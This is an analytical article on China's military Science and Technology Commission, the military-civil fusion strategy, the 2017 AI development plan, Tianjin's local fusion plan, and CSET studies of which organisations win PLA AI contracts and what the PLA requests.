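# China's Military Science and Technology Commission and Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence

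## The Science and Technology Commission and the strategy it serves

The Science and Technology Commission steers China's military research on emerging technology. It dates from January 2016 and works under the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body through which the Communist Party commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). One of the Science and Technology Commission's duties is to promote military-civil fusion in science and technology. Military-civil fusion is the national strategy of joining China's civilian and defence economies so that technology, people and money serve both.

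Chinese officials expect a great deal from the strategy in artificial intelligence (AI). The Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* reports that in June 2017 Zhou Ji, the head of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told AI experts, industry leaders and military officers that AI would be the coming decade's most important dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military applications). A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan), which made fusion one of its tasks.

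### The high command after the reform of 2015–16

The Party, not the government, controls the PLA through the CMC, which Xi Jinping chairs. Until the end of 2015, the CMC ran the military through four general departments, for staff work, political work, logistics and armaments. Each had grown into a large and fairly independent bureaucracy. In January 2016, Xi dissolved all four and placed fifteen smaller organs directly under the CMC: seven departments, three commissions and five offices.

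For research, the important change was the abolition of the General Armament Department, which had both bought the PLA's weapons and overseen long-range defence science. The reform moved procurement to a new Equipment Development Department and long-range science to the Science and Technology Commission, so that the people thinking about future technology no longer worked for the people buying weapons. The CMC has since lost senior members. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) reported that in January 2026 state media announced investigations of the CMC's first-ranked vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of its Joint Staff Department, Liu Zhenli.

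### Origin, structure and duties

The Science and Technology Commission replaced an older committee of scientists in the 2016 reform. That committee had originally provided the technical leadership of a commission for defence science and industry, which the CMC formed in 1982 by merging several older bodies. When the CMC created the General Armament Department in 1998, the committee moved into it, under the nuclear physicist Zhu Guangya.

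The commission holds theatre-deputy grade in the PLA, one step below the regional theatre commands that run operations. Its three bureaus are a general office, one for science and technology strategy, and one for innovation. Liu Guozhi was its first director. His successor was Zhao Xiaozhe, a navy vice admiral who had joined as deputy director in 2018. Zhao had left the directorship by August 2026, when Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China's Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reported that the national academies had dropped two successive heads of the commission.

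The usual account of the Science and Technology Commission's duties comes from Masaaki Yatsuzuka, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. His *China's Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA* (2021) paraphrases the list in China's 2019 defence white paper. According to that list, the Commission administers the national strategy for defence science and technology, leads cutting-edge innovation "in an organized manner", and promotes military-civil fusion in science and technology. These are all steering tasks, and none gives it authority to buy equipment.

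The division of work between the commission and the Equipment Development Department is less clear in practice. Yatsuzuka wrote that the commission "appears" to promote weapons development based on new technologies in cooperation with that department. His caution is justified, because he inferred this from the commission's origin in the General Armament Department, not from any description of its daily work. In early 2021, the commission publicly advertised posts for civilian researchers.

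Several other bodies work on the same ground, some of them under confusingly similar names.

| Body | Founded | Works under | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Commission | January 2016 | CMC | Steers military research on emerging technology |
| Equipment Development Department | January 2016 | CMC | Develops and buys weapons |
| Military Science Research Steering Committee | 2017 | CMC | Directs research at the PLA's academy and universities |
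| Integrated Development Commission | January 2017 | Party leadership | Decides fusion policy |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | March 2023 | Party Central Committee | Sets science policy for the whole country |

In 2017 the Hong Kong press compared the Military Science Research Steering Committee to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. Yatsuzuka understood the committee to cover military research in general, including basic and theoretical work, and the Science and Technology Commission to cover applied research tied to equipment. He was wary of the DARPA comparison. Yu Chuanxin and other writers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science had studied DARPA and found faults in it, including a poor match with what the different services wanted, and had concluded that China need not copy it exactly. Yatsuzuka was also unsure whether people moved between the committee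 and private industry as they do at DARPA.

The Central Science and Technology Commission is a Party body led by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024) explains that the Party set it up to raise the standing of science and to coordinate government policy on it. The Ministry of Science and Technology does its office work. English-language reports sometimes shorten its name to "Science and Technology Commission", which is also the military organ's name, so readers may need to check which one a writer means.

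### From integration to fusion

The idea behind fusion is much older than the strategy. When Deng Xiaoping began his reforms in 1978, defence came last among his Four Modernisations, after agriculture, industry, and science and technology. Arms factories short of military orders began making civilian goods, and the leadership expected a richer economy to pay for a stronger army later. This was then called *junmin jiehe*, or civil-military integration. China also began using commercial technology for military ends before the modernisation of science was properly under way, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy, the US Response, and Implications for India* (2022).

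In 2007 Hu Jintao urged the country to pursue "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics", a call that few people in the United States noticed, according to *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024). His term, *junmin ronghe*, replaced *jiehe*, which means joining two things, with *ronghe*, which means melting them into one. The new wording at least implied a shared base of technology and people instead of two industries that traded with each other. Hu did not make the idea a national strategy or create a central body to enforce it.

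On 12 March 2015, during the annual session of the legislature, Xi called on China to "deeply implement" a strategy of military-civil fusion. He repeated the message later that year at the CMC's meeting on military reform. The Observer Research Foundation dates the national strategy to 2014, but 2015 looks better founded, because Martinson (2026), in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article for The Diplomat, tied the strategy to that speech and the documents that followed. The 2015 defence white paper and the March 2016 outline of the 13th Five-Year Plan each had a subsection on fusion, and the outline singled out the sea, space and cyberspace for major projects.

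Yatsuzuka saw Xi's approach as new because it involved more kinds of organizations. Earlier leaders had worked mostly with state-owned arms makers, which formed a closed system with the PLA. Xi wanted research institutes, private companies and start-ups to feed their technology into the military quickly. One reason was that private money paid for most of China's research and development, a little under 80% by Yatsuzuka's figures. Huawei alone spent about 2.4 trillion yen on it in 2019. A military that dealt only with its traditional suppliers was therefore cut off from most of the country's inventors. The Jamestown Foundation also judged Xi's effort more serious and better resourced than earlier attempts to draw on the private sector.

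Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines military-civil fusion as a "two-way flow" in which the military and civilian sectors strengthen each other with their technology and resources. CSET uses this definition to introduce its translation of *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, a Chinese government plan from April 2017.

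### The Integrated Development Commission

By 2015 China had many committees for civil-military cooperation. One dealt with weapons research and production, another with hiring civilian firms to support the troops, and a third with training officers at civilian universities, but no single body oversaw them all. In October 2015 the Party's Central Committee called for unified leadership of military-civil fusion at the national and provincial levels.

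The Politburo, the Party's leading group of about two dozen officials, acted on this on 22 January 2017 by founding the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development (the Integrated Development Commission), with Xi at its head. (Some reference pages give February 2014, but that is when a Party group for cybersecurity was founded.) The announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017), described the commission as the central agency for "decision-making, deliberation and coordination" on major fusion questions. It reports to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the handful of top Party leaders.

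Its members were as senior as that reporting line suggests. Three members of the Standing Committee became vice-chairmen: the premier, Li Keqiang; Liu Yunshan, who ran the Party's Secretariat; and Zhang Gaoli, the vice-premier for the economy. CCAS's *Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development*, a note by an Indian research centre on the first plenary session, lists both vice-chairmen of the CMC, Xu Qiliang and Fan Changlong, as ordinary members. Analysts cited in the note took the choice of such senior people as a sign of how difficult the task was, since somebody had to overrule military and industrial groups with interests of their own.

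That first session, on 20 June 2017, was about getting started, and the members adopted working rules. Provincial fusion commissions followed, each with an office for daily business. The second session, in September 2017, turned to the defence industry. China Policy's *Promoting civil–military collaboration* lists what it called for:

- lower barriers to entry and a fair policy environment
- a restructuring of military research capacity
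- the sharing of technology, capital, information, talent and equipment
- cloud computing, big data and networked devices in military logistics, with benefits for civilian storage, health care and emergency services
- joint work on large science projects

The members also passed a 2016–20 plan for the defence science and technology industry. In March 2018 the Integrated Development Commission approved an outline of the overall fusion strategy and a scheme for national demonstration zones.

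The April 2017 plan, *“十三五”科技军民融合发展专项规划*, explains why such a body was needed. It says that fusion in science and technology lacked top-level design, that the departments concerned did not coordinate, and that nobody had set clear standards or sufficient incentives for transferring results between the military and civilian sectors.

### How the two commissions are connected

The two commissions belong to different hierarchies. The Integrated Development Commission is a Party body, and its decisions on fusion are meant to bind ministries, provinces and the military. The Science and Technology Commission is a military organ under the CMC, responsible for the science and technology part of fusion.

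The Science and Technology Commission has some documented links to military-civil fusion. Xi heads both the Integrated Development Commission and the CMC. In 2017 the CMC's two vice-chairmen also sat on the Integrated Development Commission, so the Science and Technology Commission's superiors took part in fusion policy. According to Yatsuzuka's account of the white paper, the Science and Technology Commission itself has a duty to promote fusion.

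The April 2017 plan gives the clearest account of which bodies are responsible for what. The Integrated Development Commission provides "overall guidance" for fusion work in science, and the "military and civilian science and technology authorities" jointly carry out the plan. These authorities are to hold joint meetings, keep each other informed, match tasks, and review major projects together before launching them. The plan sets sixteen tasks, ranging from shared laboratories to joint funding for basic research. Its list of frontier fields includes intelligent unmanned systems, quantum technology and future networks, but AI has no separate heading.

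The special plan does not name the authority on the military side. There is a strong inference that it is the Science and Technology Commission, because Yatsuzuka found promoting fusion in science and technology listed as a duty of the commission. Neither Xinhua's founding announcement nor the plan sets out a direct chain of command between the two commissions. Instructions seem more likely to pass through the CMC, which would fit the way the PLA guards its separation from the civilian state, but this is also an inference, based on the structure.

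### The name disappears, the offices stay

Recent Chinese policy documents rarely mention military-civil fusion. According to Martinson, Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019. It appeared in the government's annual work report every year from 2014 to 2019, but not afterward. It is also missing from the outlines of the 14th Five-Year Plan, issued in March 2021, and the 15th, issued in March 2026. Companies have also become less open about military-civil fusion. *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (The Wire China, 2024) found that listed firms had begun obscuring the name of a state-run fund that invests in dual-use technology.

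The term "military-civil fusion" was falling out of use by the 2019 white paper. Martinson found it only in passing, in a passage on one branch of the PLA, where the official English version translates it as "aligning civil and military endeavors". He seems to have overlooked the passage on the Science and Technology Commission's duties, since Yatsuzuka's paraphrase of that passage also includes the term.

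Martinson attributes this to American pressure. Vice-President Mike Pence attacked the strategy in a speech in October 2019. In May 2020 President Donald Trump suspended the entry of Chinese students and experts with ties to it, and that November he restricted investment in companies that support the PLA. The timing roughly fits, but the white paper came out in July 2019, three months before Pence's speech. If foreign criticism was the cause, the editing began before the most prominent criticism.

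The Party's Charter, as revised in 2022, still lists military-civil fusion among seven national strategies. References to the office of the Integrated Development Commission continue until at least 2022, and Shandong's provincial commission was still working in 2025. Guangdong's plan for 2021–25 hardly mentions fusion in its main text, but an appendix announces a separate provincial plan for the "deep development" of fusion. Martinson concluded that an unpublished national plan almost certainly exists as well. That goes further than the evidence, because the appendix shows only what one province intended. Still, the Charter and the surviving offices make it unlikely that Beijing has given up the strategy.

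The five-year plans use a substitute phrase for "military-civil fusion". Janes' *China to deepen civil-military fusion in 14th Five Year Plan* reported that the Party's communiqué on the 14th plan called for "an integrated national strategic system and capabilities". The 15th plan has a whole chapter on this, chapter 56, titled "Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities" in Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*.

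Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares that chapter with the plans of 2016 and 2021 and simply calls it the section on military-civil fusion. Much of the chapter repeats older language on common standards, shared resources and building military needs into major infrastructure. The additions include a procedure for the military to submit its requirements, closer alignment of military plans with local ones, and better fast-track procedures ("green channels") for bringing advanced civilian technology into military use.

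## How AI is meant to move between civilian and military hands

The "green channels" in the 2026 five-year plan are for civilian technology in general. The basic instructions for AI still come from the AI plan that the State Council released on 20 July 2017. *Intelligent everything*, an analysis from the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney, describes the State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" directive, on spreading AI through the economy, as a continuation of that plan.

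In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and the match helped to prompt the plan. Ding (2018) reported in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that two professors who advised on the plan called the victory a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. In April 2016, thinkers from the CMC and the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research academy, took part in a workshop on the match and the "intelligentization" of command and decision-making. Intelligentization is the PLA's word for building AI and related technologies into its weapons, command and support.

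### The fusion clauses

Strengthening military-civil fusion in AI is the fourth of the plan's six main tasks. The section on it is only ten sentences long in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which uses "integration" for "fusion". Three sentences concern military needs, one concerns civilian needs, and six apply to both.

The central idea is two-way transfer of technology between civilian and military use. In its AI plan, the State Council told officials in one sentence to promote such transfer for AI, and in another to "guide" defence AI toward civilian applications. It gave no example of either and no procedure. A company that wanted to use military research would first need somebody to declassify it and settle who owned it. The plan's passages on patents and protecting secrets do not deal with this problem.

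One sentence in the plan's fusion section lists the military uses of AI as command and decision-making, "military deduction" (a literal translation of a Chinese term for war-gaming and simulation) and defence equipment. The plan's research chapters cover much more that an army could use. They call for work on swarms, joint decision-making by people and machines, and autonomous unmanned aircraft, ships and vehicles. The State Council presented this work as general AI research, so it did not have to order it again for the PLA in the fusion section.

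To bring civilian researchers into defence work, research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry are to have regular ways of communicating and coordinating, and officials are to encourage civilian research teams to join major defence projects in AI. AI of all kinds is also to become "quickly embedded" in defence innovation. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay published by the Washington think tank New America, similarly describes the PLA's main interest as rapidly absorbing the private sector's AI innovations.

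The remaining clauses concern things that both sides would use. Common technical standards are one of them. They matter because software or sensors built to a civilian standard may not work with military systems, and adapting them costs time and money. Shared research facilities are another, and here a sentence elsewhere in the plan probably reaches further than the fusion section itself. It calls for military and civilian users to share "all kinds of platforms", and the platforms in question include:

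- supercomputing centres for AI
- libraries of public data and standard test sets
- open-source software and cloud services
- support systems for drones, self-driving vehicles and marine robots
- tools for testing the security of algorithms

Under the AI plan, the sharing of facilities is to follow the rules on deep military-civil fusion. Those rules are in other documents, and the plan does not explain who may use a facility, who pays for it or what terms apply.

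### Targets for industry, none for transfer

The plan has goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The industrial ones have numbers attached and the defence ones do not.

| Year | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | No goal |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | One of several fields in which AI is widely used |
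| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | Deeper and wider use, as in industry and social governance |

The industrial targets were ambitious. Ding compared them with a market researcher's estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, which meant that output had to grow tenfold in three years. He also warned that the line between "core" and "related" industries was fuzzy, so people could dispute whether China met even these targets. The defence goals are much vaguer. The first was wide use of AI in defence, set for 2025. That date has passed, but nobody can check whether China met the goal because the State Council never defined wide use.

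The plan also has no budget for fusion. Its chapter on resources relies on existing government funds, gives the market the leading role, and aims to attract private money through venture capital and public-private partnerships. The plan does not require any company to work for the PLA, and the verbs in its fusion section are "encourage", "guide" and "promote". It includes no measure of transfer, such as how many military patents companies license or how many civilian products the PLA adopts.

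Some vagueness is normal in a document of this kind. The State Council expected later work to assign tasks to particular bodies, set schedules and add annual and mid-term reviews. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year plan with specific benchmarks for products such as connected cars and service robots. Chinese officials could evidently set numerical targets for AI policy when they wanted to, so the lack of targets in the fusion section is more significant.

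### Who was put in charge

The State Council made civilian bodies responsible for carrying out the plan. The last chapter assigns coordination to a leading group on science reform and the major research projects to the Ministry of Science and Technology, where an implementation office handles daily business. The chapter mentions neither the Integrated Development Commission, which was six months old by then, nor the Science and Technology Commission.

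The military took part through the implementation office. The science ministry launched the plan's implementation at a meeting on 15 November 2017. According to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from an American technology trade group in Beijing, the office was to work with fifteen ministries and departments. Ding included the science ministry in the fifteen, while New America counted it separately. Ding added that the announcement named only two of the fifteen, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main economic planning agency.

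New America wrote that three PLA organizations had seats in the office but did not name them. The Science and Technology Commission probably held one. This is an inference from its duties, which include fusion in science, and from a single local document, a 2018 Tianjin city plan that names the commission and the science ministry as joint supervisors of a fusion project. If the commission did have a seat, the office was its most direct connection to the national AI plan.

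The ministry also set up a committee to advise on AI strategy. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists 27 members, most of them academics. Five came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the chip designer Horizon Robotics. Several others had defence backgrounds. Liu Zhong worked on intelligent systems at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and Wu Manqing specialised in defence electronics. New America's membership table lists a third, Lu Yueguang, as an expert on civil-military integration from the PLA's General Political Department. Xi had dissolved that department in January 2016, so Lu's post at the time is uncertain.

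A committee like this lets company scientists and military researchers hear what the other group needs. But it could only advise, and the ministries with power were competing with each other. A 2016 AI plan had given the lead to four agencies jointly. The 2017 AI plan put the implementation office under the science ministry and did not mention the other three, which Ding saw as a sign of infighting. The NDRC kept much influence because it could award grants to AI companies at its own discretion.

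The balance has since moved further toward the NDRC. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, China's leaders asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT appeared. They did not announce this, and Sheehan found it unclear how the coordination worked or how well. The science ministry, which serves as the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, now concentrates on long-range strategy. Accounts of who runs fusion in AI are therefore likely to be out of date if they rely on the 2017 arrangements.

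### Company platforms and universities

The first channel to open was a set of company platforms. At the November 2017 meeting, the science ministry chose four companies and assigned each a field: self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. Each company was to build an open platform from its own technology that other firms could use to develop products.

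New America pointed out that none of the four projects was new and that officials seemed keen to take credit for them. It also judged that government institutes such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences could not match these companies' research facilities. This helps explain why the planners turned to the companies and why the PLA would want access to what they build. The plan's sharing clause would in principle let military users onto such platforms. But USITO's notice of the launch describes a way for technology to pass from large civilian companies to smaller ones, and mentions no military task for any of the four projects and no military technology going into them.

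Universities are a second channel. In April 2018, the Ministry of Education issued a plan for AI in higher education, which CSET translated as *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. The plan lists military-civil fusion among the strategies that guide the ministry's work, alongside innovation-driven development and "strengthening China with talented people". This made fusion part of official policy for universities, but it does not commit any particular laboratory to a military project or show what military researchers might give universities in return.

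### Tianjin's action plan

Local governments had to turn these general instructions into projects. In 2018 Tianjin, a port city south-east of Beijing that ranks as a province, published an action plan for fusion in "intelligent technologies". The plan covers 2018 to 2020, with an outlook to 2025, and was meant to carry out both the 2017 AI plan and the April 2017 special plan on fusion in science and technology. CSET, which summarised it in English, considered it among the most detailed of the many local fusion plans.

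In the plan, "intelligent technologies" is a loose label. It covers projects on AI, drones and brain-computer interfaces, but also on rocket welding, nuclear isotope separation and rust removal, so counting the whole plan as military AI would overstate how much AI is in it. One of the plan's few numerical targets is to complete 40 technical upgrades in rocket manufacturing by 2020. Another is a supercomputer processor with at least 256 cores, for uses that include deep learning. The city also hoped to incubate dozens of "assassin's mace" products, a Chinese expression for weapons that give a weaker side a decisive advantage.

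The AI work depended mainly on the PLA's own research bodies. The first of the plan's main tasks was closer cooperation with the Academy of Military Sciences on cutting-edge AI. The partners were to work on intelligent operating systems and drones and to create a fusion innovation centre. Tianjin also wanted more cooperation between two PLA universities and two innovation centres in its Binhai district. One of the universities, the National University of Defense Technology, had a member on the national AI advisory committee. Military scientists would bring knowledge of what the PLA needed, and Tianjin would supply civilian laboratories, engineers and companies.

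The Science and Technology Commission has a part in a separate project, a "collaborative innovation platform" for military and civilian science. Tianjin was to build it under the guidance of the commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The platform would work roughly as follows:

1. Officials bring together the needs of the military and of local industry.
2. They match those needs with research teams and companies in the region.
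3. Local companies bid on the platform for research and production contracts on PLA-related projects.

The plan calls this a "through train" for civilian companies into the arms industry. The project joins a military organ, a civilian ministry and a city government, so it illustrates what the commission's duty to promote fusion can mean in practice. CSET's summary does not identify who sets the requirements or chooses the winning bids.

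The Science and Technology Commission provides guidance for Tianjin's platform, which helps companies find existing contracts, including production contracts. This is closer to a broker's work than to DARPA's funding of high-risk research, so the platform offers little support for the common comparison between the commission and DARPA. The platform does show that guidance and matchmaking are part of the commission's job, but the commission also does other things, so one platform is not enough to judge the comparison.

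Funding is the weakest part of the plan. CSET found no explanation of how the city would fund its objectives. The drafters did name some possible sources, including central government subsidies, the local Haihe Industry Fund, bank products and corporate bonds, but gave no sums. Ding reported that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry in June 2017, but it is unclear whether any of that was available for military projects. The plan also provides for regular progress reviews, with few details of how they would work.

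### What was supposed to come back

Tianjin's plan puts more emphasis on moving technology from military to civilian use than the national plan does. It calls for selling products with military or state origins on the open market, including Long March rockets, Rainbow drones, the Phytium processor and the Kylin operating system. Private companies would get access to defence laboratories and large military-industrial installations "in an orderly way", and would be allowed to find new applications for military technology. The plan also calls for turning aerospace technology into medical instruments, teaching equipment and night-vision systems for cars.

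Two of the AI-related projects were meant to serve both military and civilian users from the start. One is on brain-computer interfaces, which use machine learning to read patterns of brain activity. The researchers were to develop brain-controlled wheelchairs for disabled people, brain-controlled sniper rifles and brain-controlled unmanned vehicles, and then sell the technology for weapons, medicine and entertainment. The other is a testing centre that Tianjin planned to build, based on research at the National University of Defense Technology on how networked devices sense and authenticate. The military would use the centre to experiment with its own networks, and civilian users would test systems for traffic, elderly care and smart buildings. This is the plan's clearest example of a civilian service that starts from military research.

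These were all intentions. CSET's summary gives no count of licences, sales or companies that had taken up military technology, and a document written in 2018 cannot show what happened afterward. Tianjin described a platform with supervisors and a bidding process for companies that wanted to sell to the PLA, but it offered companies that wanted military technology only permission and a promise to create a mechanism. The nearest thing to a working institution for moving military technology into companies is a base in Binhai belonging to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which exists to turn research results into commercial products. Tianjin hoped to draw on its staff, although its field is medicine rather than AI.

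## Who supplies AI to the Chinese military

Tianjin's planners promised civilian companies a way to bid for PLA contracts, and the PLA's announcements show who has been winning such contracts since. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. To their knowledge, no published study has used a larger dataset of this kind.

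### How CSET sorted the notices

The three CSET researchers first searched military procurement notices for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then tested each match by searching the project's title for further keywords and by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini model compare the notice with a written definition of "AI-related". A person decided only when the two results differed. The researchers also used the model to extract the price, the winner and the other bidders, and checked a subset by hand.

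The dataset defines AI broadly to include AI software, hardware that may carry or enable it, and the collection or labelling of data, but not medical systems. The words "software", "data" and "server" in a title all count as AI keywords. The dataset therefore includes many drones, simulators and data systems, and its totals probably overstate the PLA's public spending on AI in a narrow sense.

In all, 3,789 organizations appeared as bidders and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers credited a subsidiary's wins to its parent if the subsidiary disclosed the link. They then studied the 338 organizations with two or more wins, sorting them into three groups: state-owned enterprises (companies that report state ownership), nontraditional vendors (companies that do not), and research institutions (mostly universities).

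### Contracts and money

| Group | Suppliers | Contracts | Share of contracts | Value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

The shares are calculated from the study's figures and cover only the 338 repeat winners. The contract total for state-owned enterprises is also an estimate. Dividing their $242.9 million by their average contract value gives 325 contracts with a published price, and the other 21% of their contracts had no published price.

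Nontraditional vendors won almost half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money. State-owned enterprises won about a quarter of the contracts and nearly two-thirds of the money, because their average contract was more than four times as large as a nontraditional vendor's. The gap per supplier was even wider, with state-owned enterprises earning an average of about $6.1 million each over the two years and nontraditional vendors about $415,000. The number of contracts is a fair guide to how many new companies can sell to the PLA, but the money is a better guide to which suppliers it trusts with large projects.

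The researchers did not classify companies that won only one contract, which makes each group's share of the money less certain. These companies received about $148 million of the $535.5 million in priced contracts in the dataset. If all of them were nontraditional vendors, that group would have received about as much as the state-owned enterprises. That is an extreme assumption, but nontraditional vendors made up three-quarters of the suppliers with two to nine contracts, so many of the one-time winners are probably similar companies, and nontraditional vendors' real share of the money is likely to be above 26%.

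These are small sums for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year, but the number of contracts is growing. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They could not compare full years because some notices from early 2023 are missing.

### The established suppliers

Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars, command systems and other military electronics, led the defence conglomerates with 90 contracts from 155 recorded bids.

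CETC has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes. One in Nanjing won five contracts, including one worth $5.1 million for a system to gather and use large amounts of data. That contract was worth about thirty times the average for a nontraditional vendor. Research institutes belonging to state-owned enterprises won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than the 243 nontraditional vendors combined. This was more than half of the contract money that went to state-owned enterprises.

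The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main network of state research institutes, won 92 contracts, slightly more than CETC, but they were worth only $19.8 million. Its Institute of Automation was to develop algorithms for processing audio and detecting magnetic anomalies.

The Seven Sons of National Defence, seven public universities with deep ties to the defence industry, won 114 contracts. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won 33 of them, including one of about $167,000 for a system in which people and machines make decisions together. In another applied military project, Harbin Engineering University was to model how a swarm of underwater vehicles could reorganize itself during a mission.

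The Academy and the Seven Sons accounted for almost half of the research institutions' contracts. Most of the other institutions were civilian universities, some with no well-known military links. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their defence ties pose to foreign partners. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had not assessed the other eight. East China Normal University, which the institute rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

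### The newcomers

iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. They included a speech-processing and translation system and software to support decisions. The company used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, the speech-recognition company that the science ministry chose for a national AI platform in 2017. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners turned out to be iFlytek executives. iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other state bodies. CSET still counts iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because the company does not report such a tie.

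Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker with six contracts, is an even less clear case. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. Tengden sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. CSET describes this as one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership selling the PLA a complete weapons system. The sale opened a market that the defence conglomerates had kept to themselves, but Tengden's state funding and its founder's background show that a "nontraditional" supplier in these figures is not always private, let alone independent of the state.

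Many of the nontraditional vendors are young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010. Of the 214 companies in the study whose shareholders had committed less than $10 million in capital, all but six were nontraditional vendors.

McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data were not under US sanctions. However, iFlytek, the Nanjing institute and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which makes exports to named organizations subject to a licence. A list of names works best against a few large suppliers that rarely change, and is harder to keep up to date when there are hundreds of small ones. Even so, the researchers advised against blanket bans on work with Chinese universities, because such bans could also end useful research.

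### Gaps in the data

The dataset contains no classified purchases. The defence conglomerates probably have a larger share of these, since China still shields them from competition for major weapons. A company that does well in a public tender can gain access to contracts that the PLA never advertises, so the dataset may also miss later work by newcomers.

The study's evidence on competition is weaker than its evidence on who won. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61% of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders, and state-owned enterprises won 63%. McFaul and colleagues thought these similar rates challenged the view that state-owned enterprises face little competition, although they warned that the bid data were incomplete. The rates are very weak evidence because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, which leaves out other losing bids.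 Some notices are also for sole-source purchases, in which the supplier has no rival. The calculation covers only organizations that won at least twice, so it excludes every company that kept bidding and losing.

The buyers in the contracts the study describes were mostly PLA bodies and sometimes state-owned defence companies. The study does not name the Science and Technology Commission among them, so none of the contracts can be traced to it. The study is therefore evidence about military-civil fusion in general, not about the commission's own work. It also does not establish whether fusion policy caused the pattern.

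### What the PLA asks for

Award notices reveal little about what the military hopes to do with its purchases. For that, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, turned to more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The requests included:

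- a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
- software to recognize submarines and other underwater targets from sonar data
- algorithms to work out the orbits of satellites and detect changes in them
- a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes
- a security system with over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses

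The PLA repeatedly requested AI to support commanders' decisions, a military use named in the 2017 AI plan. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA has particular reason to want this support because it lacks trust in its officers' ability to make decisions. Many other requests were for ways to counter American strengths, especially submarines and satellites.

Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system and concluded that the PLA was buying prototypes to find out what worked. The low average value of the nontraditional vendors' contracts fits that conclusion. The public requests were meant to attract companies new to military work, yet many required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. That rule excludes the youngest start-ups, which a military looking for new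 ideas might want.

The 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because the requests include early notices of intent and calls for price quotations, and a single purchase may have produced several documents. Probasco and colleagues also left out references to individual requests because the documents were sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders cannot trace the buyers or check whether the Science and Technology Commission was one of them. The researchers also did not know which projects had produced something the PLA later used.

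### Civilian language models

Since at least October 2024, the PLA has also been asking for specific commercial language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the trained weights of many of their models, so anyone can download them and run them on a closed network. A contractor can therefore build a military system on a DeepSeek model without DeepSeek's help or knowledge.

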